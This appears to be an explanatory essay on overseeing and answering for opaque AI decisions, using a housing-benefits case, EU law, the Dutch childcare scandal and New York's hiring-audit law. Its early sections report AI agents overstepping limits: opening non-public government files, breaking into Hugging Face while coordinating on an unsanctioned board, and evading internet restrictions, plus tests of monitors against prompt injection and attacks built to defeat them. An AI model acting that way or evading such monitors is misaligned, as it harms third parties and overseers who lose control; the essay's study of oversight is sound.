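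An automated monitor can check more actions than any human workforce could, but like the agents, it is a learned system that can be wrong. The number of actions it blocks doesn't show how many dangerous ones it allowed. A low number could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong, and the number would also be zero if someone had switched the monitor off by mistake.

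Tests with known answers are more informative. When Anthropic tried an early version of the Claude Code check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to tidy up some work doesn't authorise overwriting its history. The software has to guess what the user meant, so asking about consent is a good use of the few interruptions people will tolerate.

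The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's commentary. Anthropic withholds the commentary so that the agent can't use it to get an action approved, which also means the check doesn't depend on the agent's stated reasons being faithful. But in that version the check ran on another Claude model, so it and the agent could share blind spots.

Outside testing gives firmer grounds for trust if the test is hard enough. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack its agents. None of 720 attempts (72 scenarios run ten times each) succeeded against three Claude models with the check switched on. Counting only the scenarios as independent raises the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate from 0.4 per cent to about 4.1 per cent. More importantly, the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per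 cent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so it had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming work. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7 per cent of attacks designed to defeat it, down from 12 per cent. An organisation using such a monitor would need to run a similar test with the actions that would be dangerous in its own work, and repeat it whenever the monitor or the agent changes.

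Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working infrastructure themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment only if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to think. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated checking would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several subscription plans. As a result, many people who are not programmers will rely on a monitor they cannot test.

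The public depends on outsiders with better access to judge how well monitors supervise AI agents. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access comparable to that of its employees. A November 2026 review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of what to expect. METR analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks to measure how fast the company's AI development was accelerating. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR had unprecedented access, but that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail it could publish. A similar review of monitors could be valuable, but the public would need to see at least their miss rates.

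### Noticing a problem and stopping it

Command includes the power to stop a system, but that power is useless until somebody notices a problem. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, so it could not respond before then, however much authority it had over the agent. It told the Australian government in September. That further delay was a different failure, because people at the company already knew about the incident.

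If an agent does harm at a steady rate *r*, the total harm before it stops is

*r* × (time to notice + time to stop).

Suppose the benefits office's agent sends ten letters a day to wrong addresses, nobody notices for 60 days, and stopping it takes one more day. The agent would send 610 letters to wrong addresses. An instant off switch would prevent 10 of them, while noticing the error in half the time would prevent 300. Offices that test the off switch should therefore also test how long staff take to notice a planted error.

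Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face raised the alarm first, disclosing the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Reading the messages and files at one a minute would have taken a full-time reader almost nine months.

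Once OpenAI knew, it used its power to stop. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-using training, testing and operation of its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press connected this pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, the first pause had given the company time to add safeguards but had not ensured that they would work.

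In September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six cases, according to *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* in The Indian Express. Such reports help outsiders learn from known failures, but they can't include incidents the company hasn't discovered.

The strongest example of command in these months is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October but shelved it after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). To make this decision, OpenAI needed a test that exposed the problem before customers had the model and managers who were willing to give up a launch because of the result, but it did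 not need to explain why the model overstepped. A benefits office that rents its agent has no say in whether the developer releases a model, but it can still refuse to let the agent send letters.

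## Accountability: what can be demanded and shown after an opaque decision

Once the refusal letter has gone out, the director's command and the caseworker's review can no longer prevent the mistake, but the housing applicant can still demand that somebody answer for it. What she learns depends on who has to respond to whom and on what the office recorded at the time.

Accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Mark Bovens gave this definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) because the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he wanted a way to establish whether an official or an EU agency was accountable to anybody.

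| Element | In the housing case |
|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The benefits office, and a court that hears appeals |
| An obligation | The office must respond even if it would rather not |
| Explanation and justification | The office states what it did and argues that this was right |
| The actor's conduct | How the office bought, tested and used the system, and how it handled her claim |
| Questions | The court asks what the caseworker checked |
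| Judgement | The court finds the refusal lawful or unlawful |
| Possible consequences | The court annuls the refusal |

Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because an actor who risks nothing is merely supplying information. The consequences don't have to be legal penalties, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, but they can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Having to explain oneself in front of television cameras also counts as a consequence.

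The office may have to answer to several forums that assess different things. A court examines the decision about this applicant, while the city council considers whether the system is worth keeping. The council could accept an error rate of 5 per cent even if the court finds the refusal of her application indefensible.

Responsibility is about whose task something was, or who deserves blame for how it turned out. The caseworker was responsible for checking her file, but nobody is accountable if no one can make the caseworker or the office explain the refusal. A director may also be accountable to the council for a caseworker's mistake. Bovens notes that French, German, Dutch and several other languages have no separate word for accountability, which makes it easy to confuse with responsibility in European policy documents.

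### A published log with nobody to answer to

Suppose the benefits office publishes a log of every application it scores, with names removed. The log has 20,000 rows a year, each giving the date, district, model version, score and decision. A tenants' group downloads it, notices that one district has twice the refusal rate of its neighbour, and writes to the office to ask why. The office doesn't reply, and no rule requires it to.

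The office is transparent but not accountable, because the group can examine its information but can't compel an answer or change anything. Bovens treats openness as an important precondition for accountability, since a forum needs information, but publishing information doesn't oblige anyone in particular to examine it.

The same log could support accountability if the council's audit committee had to examine it every quarter and could summon the director and suspend the system. Those powers would not be enough without the log, because the director could truthfully say that nobody remembers what happened in March.

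### What a record of the refused claim can show

A good record of the applicant's refusal might contain the following entries.

| Item | Entry | What a court could establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 14, with a stored copy | Which model scored her, and how it scores an altered file |
| Inputs | All 300 items, with sources and dates | Whether any fact about her was wrong or out of date |
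| Output | 0.81, against a threshold of 0.75 | What the caseworker saw |
| Reviewer | A named caseworker who could override | Whom to question |
| Time spent | File open for 3 minutes 40 seconds | Whether a full check was possible |
| Evidence consulted | Tenancy agreement opened, income records not opened | What the caseworker never looked at |
| Tests before deployment | 100 errors in 2,000 files | What the director knew when approving the system |

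Some log entries can disprove a claim more easily than they can prove one. If a full check takes an hour, a record that the file was open for 3 minutes 40 seconds rules out a thorough review. A record of an hour would not prove that one took place, since the caseworker may have left the file open over lunch. A log mostly records presence, and Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns policymakers against confusing human presence with human judgement.

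The stored copy of the model is the most valuable item because an expert can still run experiments on the version that scored her. If the office used a language model instead, it would also have to keep the instructions, the settings and every document the model retrieved. Even then, a second run might produce a different answer.

None of this shows why the model weighted the inputs as it did. An experiment might establish that she would have scored 0.70 with another postcode, but it would not show what in the training data made postcode matter so much, or whether it should matter.

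An account of an opaque decision therefore describes what people did: who chose the system, what they knew about its errors, who reviewed the claim and what that person looked at. The office can give this account in full even if it cannot explain the score, so accountability is still possible when the system is opaque.

But the office must also justify its conduct, which is harder. If the score is its only ground for refusing, its best justification is that two out of three recommendations to refuse are right. A court could reasonably find that this doesn't justify refusing somebody who meets every published condition. If the office can point to a condition that the applicant fails, the refusal may be justified whatever happened inside the model.

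### Logging under Article 12

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article will apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

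Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The article sets no such list for a system that scores housing claims. Its supplier could plausibly comply with a log of only versions, times and scores. The office would then have to record the caseworker and the evidence itself, probably in its case files.

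The office must keep logs for at least six months. That is long enough for an applicant who appeals after three months, but too short for a lawyer who suspects discrimination and wants to compare two years of refusals, unless another law requires the office to keep the logs longer.

Article 12 does not give the applicant a right to read the log. The Act lets the competent authorities request logs from providers, so providers answer for their logs mainly to those authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that several member states have not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems. Until they do, a provider there could keep perfect logs that no regulator is responsible for reading.

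### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people like the applicant a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of Annex III system. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the applicant would still have this right if the caseworker had signed it. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

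It is uncertain whether the applicant can use Article 86 today. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it was not postponed. However, it concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk was postponed. The office could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists systems like this one. Until a court decides, she would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

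Even when the right clearly applies, the office might answer that its system estimated a high risk and that a caseworker reviewed the estimate and agreed. This answer describes the system's role accurately but gives her nothing to dispute. A court would have to decide whether it is "meaningful".

The GDPR contains an older right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). An Austrian mobile phone company, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet told her that certain social and demographic data received "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that she was owed a better explanation, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce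 the ruling because they thought she had already been told enough.

The Viennese court that heard CK's challenge found that the information given to her, including a score, indicated very good credit, but the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to afford €10 a month. On that court's findings, she had received an explanation of a different result from the one used against her.

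The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so a plausible account of some other calculation would not be enough. Neither would a complicated formula or a description of every step, since she could not be expected to understand either. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The EESC took a similar position in 2019, when it said people need to understand the underlying logic of decisions rather than the mechanisms.

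The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which an organisation can give even for an opaque model. The ruling therefore doesn't ban opaque models, but it makes it hard for an organisation to argue that its model is too complex to explain.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The Court held that a company must give allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or a court, which examines it and decides how much the person requesting it may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret.

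CK's own ability to check the explanation is more limited. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had recommended giving her the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have tested whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice did not make this list a minimum requirement, so a person may have to rely on an authority to test the explanation.

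The case also took more than five years to get from the Austrian decision to the judgment in Luxembourg, which still didn't end the dispute. The Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains. A person can manage for a while without a particular phone contract, but the housing applicant may be evicted before a case this long is over.

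### What an audit can find

An auditor can look for errors without waiting for anyone to complain. Suppose an auditor draws *n* decisions at random and a proportion *p* of all decisions are flawed. The chance that the sample contains at least one flawed decision is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An auditor who checks 100 records chosen at random has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one flawed decision if 2 per cent of decisions are flawed, but only about a 10 per cent chance if 0.1 per cent are. At that lower rate, the auditor would need about 3,000 records to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such decision.

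The auditor must also recognise the flaw. If an auditor spots a share *s* of the flawed decisions in the sample, *p* in the formula becomes *p* × *s*. With a flaw rate of 2 per cent, the chance of finding at least one flawed decision falls from 87 per cent to 55 per cent if *s* is 40 per cent, and to 18 per cent if *s* is 10 per cent. An auditor who only checks that each refusal carries a caseworker's signature will find nothing wrong in the applicant's case, because the caseworker signed it.

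Choosing which records to check can help more than checking slightly more of them. If one decision in 1,000 is flawed, the benefits office makes 20 flawed decisions a year. If all 20 are among the 3,000 applications that the system recommends refusing, a random sample of 100 records from that group has a 49 per cent chance of including at least one. Sampling only that group would miss any mistakes elsewhere.

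The definition of the decision also matters. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited seven stages of a hiring process run by Barcelona's public employment agency, including automated processing, human analysts' choices and employers' decisions. Disparities can arise from the way these stages interact, so an audit of the software alone could miss them. In the housing case, an auditor who studies only scored applications will overlook the people who gave up halfway through the online form.

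### New York's hiring law

New York City has tested mandatory audits since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. Employers that use such software must disclose this to candidates, commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the audit.

The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

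In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not have used such software and some may have decided that theirs was outside the law's scope. Outsiders could not tell which explanation applied to a given employer. The study calls this "null compliance", and it prevents researchers from counting the employers who don't comply.

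Human involvement can exempt an employer from the law. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* explains that employers are not covered if human managers play the predominant role in the decision. An auditor quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) said that many employers claimed exemption because their software did not entirely replace human decision-making. That argument is weak, because the law also covers software whose output counts for more than any other criterion. But employers who make it are unlikely to be challenged, so a nominal human reviewer can help them avoid an audit.

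The published audits are also hard to learn from. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 of them, from 44 reports. Most reports used data from real applicants, but employers may rely on data pooled from several companies, so readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer being audited. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In some cases, auditors had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results can't be used to judge how the software treats anyone.

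Missing data can greatly change the result. Suppose that, in the example with 100 women, another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the software rejected, it selected 40 of 150 women, and the impact ratio falls to 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and when they instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

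Combining results from different jobs can hide discrimination too. Suppose an employer uses the same software for two jobs, and 100 men and 100 women apply for each. The software selects 50 men and 25 women for one job, and 25 men and 50 women for the other. Overall it selects 75 of each, a ratio of 1, although the ratio for each job is 0.5. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not address the difference between overall and per-job ratios.

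Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the responsible city department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

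Bovens's definition helps show where the law failed. It obliged employers to publish information and provided for fines of up to $1,500 a day, but jobseekers could not sue under it, and the department seldom questioned what employers published. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action, so employers may have had little reason to expect a fine.

The city also depends on disclosure when it supervises itself. A Comptroller's report described in City & State (2026) found that New York City relies on its own agencies to say which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, but without an independent search nobody can tell whether that reflects better reporting or more tools.

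### The turn to outside auditors

In 2026, American policymakers also turned to outside auditors for AI developers. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 does this through legislation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and not legally enforceable. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

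An external auditor can find problems that a company's own staff miss or prefer not to report. But if the auditor reports only to the company's board, the board is the forum, and the public has to trust its response. A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks bad publicity and perhaps political pressure, which count as consequences in Bovens's sense. These consequences depend on someone outside the company learning what the auditor found. Legislation can go further by giving auditors a right to documents and penalizing companies that refuse to hand them over.

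Who selects and pays the auditor matters. Gerchick and colleagues describe one New York auditor who declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit by that auditor that reported a failure. This doesn't prove that the auditor was biased, because companies may have kept unfavourable results private where they could. But outsiders who see only passes learn very little from another one.

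### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In the Netherlands, courts, an ombudsman, a data protection authority and parliament could all examine the tax authority's decisions, yet wronged families waited years for redress. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, it used a machine-learning risk model to select applications for closer checks. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. An official had to review each high-risk file by hand but received no information about why the model had flagged it.

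If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax authority could reclaim the entire year's allowance, even when only a small part was in dispute. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, which could ruin them financially. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted this all-or-nothing approach for years.

The risk model was only one cause of the scandal. Officials suspected some of the best-known victims because they were investigating the families' childminding agency. Explaining the risk score would not have protected these families, since the harsh repayment rule applied regardless of how officials had found a file.

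| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Officials stop the allowances of more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency |
| March 2017 | A legal adviser inside the tax authority writes that it treated these families wrongly and should compensate them |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman publicly criticises the tax authority's conduct and recommends compensation |
| October 2019 | The Council of State abandons the all-or-nothing approach |
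| July 2020 | The Dutch data protection authority finds that the use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary committee reports "unprecedented injustice", and the government promises victims at least €30,000 each |
| January 2021 | The cabinet resigns |
| December 2021 | The data protection authority fines the tax authority €2.75 million |

The adviser's memo shows that a record achieves little if it never reaches a forum. The memo described the problem accurately in 2017, but parliament did not see it until 2020. When parents asked for their own files in 2019, some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Courts heard parents' appeals but enforced the repayment rule instead of questioning it.

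The data protection authority could condemn the model without explaining individual scores, because it could see that nationality was an input and judge that the tax authority had no lawful reason to use it. An auditor who had asked for the list of inputs while the model was running could have raised the same objection years earlier.

The consequences for those in charge were mostly political. The junior finance minister resigned in December 2019. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker and also led the next government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. A public body paid the fine with public money.

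In the meantime, the families had carried the debts, and some had lost their homes. The promise of €30,000 came more than six years after the 2014 decisions, and in 2024 many parents were still waiting for officials to assess their full losses.

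## Responsibility and liability: who answers for an output nobody foresaw

Dutch prosecutors opened no criminal investigation into the tax authority, but the state still owed the families money. Blame and compensation depend on different conditions, so one can apply without the other. A duty to answer questions has a third basis, which is the role a person holds.

| | What it depends on | In the benefits office |
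|---|---|---|
| Blame | A person contributed to the harm, could have foreseen it and could have prevented it | A caseworker sees that the applicant qualifies and refuses her anyway |
| Duty to answer | A role or rule obliges someone to explain what happened | The director explains a caseworker's mistake to the council |
| Duty to compensate | A law, contract or promise makes someone bear the loss | The office pays the missed rent support although nobody was careless |

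As a condition of blame, contribution includes failing to do something one ought to have done. Foreseeability covers what a person should have known, so a caseworker who never opens a file can't plead ignorance of its contents. Control means having had a real alternative.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets these conditions, because nobody could foresee or control the output. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) notes that people also use the term for a lack of public accountability, which an institution can supply even when nobody is to blame.

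Suppose experiments on the stored copy of version 14 eventually reveal why the housing applicant scored 0.81. The model raises the score of any file from one old type of scanner, because officials had refused an unusually large share of the past claims scanned on it. The shelter that helped her apply still uses that type. No programmer wrote this rule, the software company never knew of it, and the caseworker could not have found it in the file. They all contributed to the refusal without foreseeing the error behind it.

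### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from a 2004 paper of that name by Andreas Matthias, which starts from the way people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

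Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift changed its own settings after installation.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
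2. Programmers of learning machines lose this knowledge and control, because training and surroundings shape the behaviour.
3. Machines that must adapt to changing surroundings have to learn while in use, so some mistakes in use are unavoidable.
4. People often can't supervise the machine, because it has more information than they do, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
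6. Therefore a growing number of harms will occur for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias accepts that some accidents have no culprit. If a technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

Premise 3 doesn't fit the benefits office. Its model changes only when the software company retrains it, and the company can test each version before release. Premise 5 is weaker still, since a readable points table might have been enough. If so, people could have chosen the table instead of the opaque system.

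The crux is what premise 2 requires a person to foresee. Matthias considers the reply that manufacturers can predict errors statistically, and rejects it because a statistic is no guarantee against an individual error. But we often blame people for harm they could predict only as a rate. A bottling company that knows one bottle in 10,000 explodes, and sells a million anyway, is to blame for about 100 explosions even though it can't predict which bottles will explode. The director who saw 100 errors in 2,000 test files is in a similar position.

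His argument is stronger when the kind of error was unforeseeable, but whether it was depends on how the error is described. Nobody could have been expected to foresee that scanner type would raise a score, but anyone who builds such models should foresee that one may rely on some irrelevant feature of the files, and should check for this. The software company may therefore be to blame if it didn't check. If it checked thoroughly, with good methods, and still missed the scanner's effect, there is a real gap in responsibility.

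### Three replies

Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) separates fatalists, who think the gap can't be closed, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb it, and places several constructive proposals between them. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), no solution to the moral version of the gap is generally accepted.

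One reply is that whoever chose to use an unpredictable system is responsible for that choice, just as people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. This argument works well against a director who bought the system without testing it, but less well against a careful one. Suppose that caseworkers alone wrongly refused 8 per cent of applicants and the system, after review, wrongly refuses 4 per cent. Adopting it was reasonable, and a reasonable choice doesn't become blameworthy because one of the expected errors affected a particular applicant. The director must still explain the choice to her, so there is always someone to question, but there is someone to blame only when the risk was a bad one to take.

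Users, developers, deployers and third parties can all influence what an AI agent does, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that none of them has complete control, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. The law can't hold the agent responsible either, because the agent has no legal personhood. But since each person has some control, more than one can be partly to blame, for example if a developer ignored a warning and a user gave the agent needless access to a bank account.

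Institutions can also accept responsibility in advance. The council might resolve that it will answer for every scored refusal, reopen any that an applicant disputes, and pay what it owes with interest. Applicants would then not have to find out whose mistake it was. The EESC has similarly called for rules that make people or legal entities responsible. But accepting responsibility doesn't make someone blameworthy. A councillor who volunteers to take the blame for the scanner rule has done nothing wrong, and punishing that councillor would be scapegoating. It also matters who accepts responsibility, because an office that makes each caseworker sign a statement of full responsibility for the score moves the burden to the person with the least control over the model.

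The simplest reply is that compensation doesn't require blame. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. For the applicant, who needs rent money, this may settle most of what matters. But it doesn't satisfy people who want somebody punished. The philosopher John Danaher calls the result a retribution gap, and the danger is that the public or a prosecutor will blame whoever was nearest.

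Together, the replies leave a much smaller gap than Matthias described. The remaining harms either come from a reasonable risk or are of a kind that careful people had no way to discover. Medicine has such cases too, as when a properly tested drug injures a patient through a mechanism nobody knew about.

### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to design systems to prevent the gap. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two necessary conditions.

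The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A change in either should change what the system does. The applicant is eligible, so the system should recommend approval, but it should have recommended refusal if she had been ineligible. If the council relaxes its savings limit, the system's recommendations should change accordingly.

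Their example of failure is a classifier that seems to distinguish wolves from huskies but actually detects snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It does well until someone shows it a husky in the snow. The scanner rule has the same kind of fault. But tracking doesn't make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and it does exactly what the commander wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the condition as met. The attack is a crime, and the commander is clearly to blame.

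The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects its use may have, and that other people may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. It extends an ordinary judgement about drunk drivers, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but are responsible because they chose to drink.

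The same person must meet both parts. Suppose the software company's engineers know the model is unreliable for people without an address history, but think the office is responsible for its use. The director accepts that responsibility but believes the model is reliable for everyone. Each meets only one part, so nobody meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the military version of this case as a responsibility gap. This gap differs from Matthias's because the company had the knowledge and could have passed it on.

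They also give users a duty to check, before relying on a system, that it will let them meet their obligations. A pilot should find out before take-off how the collision-avoidance system behaves and when to overrule it. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. A supplier whose contract forbids the office from testing the model has broken this duty, even if no applicant has been harmed yet.

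Opacity doesn't automatically prevent tracing, because the condition requires an understanding of capabilities and possible effects, which a director can largely get from tests and records. But a formal duty to have this understanding isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war-crimes prosecutor, Dan Saxon, who lists six matters a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could take over its software. They doubt that commanders could in practice assess them all.

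Opacity also hides some effects from everyone. Before the experiments, no one understood how the scanner affected a score. The director was arguably in a position to understand that some fault like this might exist, but if such a vague understanding is enough, almost any deployer would meet the standard.

Opacity is a bigger problem for the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the right reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". An opaque model can get good test results by relying on the wrong feature. Testers can catch this by changing one feature at a time, as someone could have done by moving the husky into the snow, but only for features they think to change. An office's director can therefore take full responsibility for the decision to use a system even though the office cannot show that the system responds to the reasons the director cares about.

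### One signature, three reviews

In all three of the following versions of the case, the applicant qualifies, but the system recommends refusal, the caseworker signs, and the refusal letter goes out.

In the first, the caseworker signs after 30 seconds. If the office allows an hour and the caseworker wanted to leave early, the caseworker is to blame, since anyone in that job can foresee that an unread file may contain an error. If a manager set the pace, the manager bears most of the blame. The system recommends refusal in 3,000 cases a year, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours. A manager who budgets only that much time has in effect decided that nobody will check them. The caseworker may still deserve some blame for never objecting.

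In the second version, the caseworker spends an hour on the file, has every relevant document and telephones the landlord. The one point that calls for judgement is whether two months at her sister's flat broke her period of residence, and the caseworker gets it wrong. A careful person could have made the same mistake, so the caseworker deserves little or no blame. The director might deserve some if the rule was needlessly vague. Possibly nobody is to blame, and that would be equally true without the software.

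In the third case, the manager has told staff never to override. The caseworker has no control over the result, and the manager who took that control away is to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case from moral philosophy, in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot or see them all shot. Responsibility traces back to the captain, who set up the choice. But the caseworker is freer than Jim, because a caseworker who notices the error can report it or tell the applicant how to appeal. A caseworker who does neither is partly to blame, though less so if speaking up would mean losing the job.

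Only blame moves between these versions. The office owes the applicant an answer, a corrected decision and the missing money every time.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the person who signed off often takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for operators who take the blame for a system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human.

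One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought it held too much water. The control room gave them no direct reading of the water level, and managers had tolerated a recurring filter fault for weeks. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing it mainly to human error.

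Elish opens her paper with a more recent death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. At the wheel sat a safety driver whose job was to take over in an emergency.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Smart Cities Dive, it kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "other" and pedestrian labels, couldn't predict her path, and recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. At about 45 miles per hour, a car covers some 24 metres in 1.2 seconds, less than the roughly 29 metres it needs to stop under hard braking. In 5.6 seconds it covers more than 110 metres. The safety driver could have used that time, but Bus & Motorcoach News reports that the interior video shows her looking down towards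 her phone.

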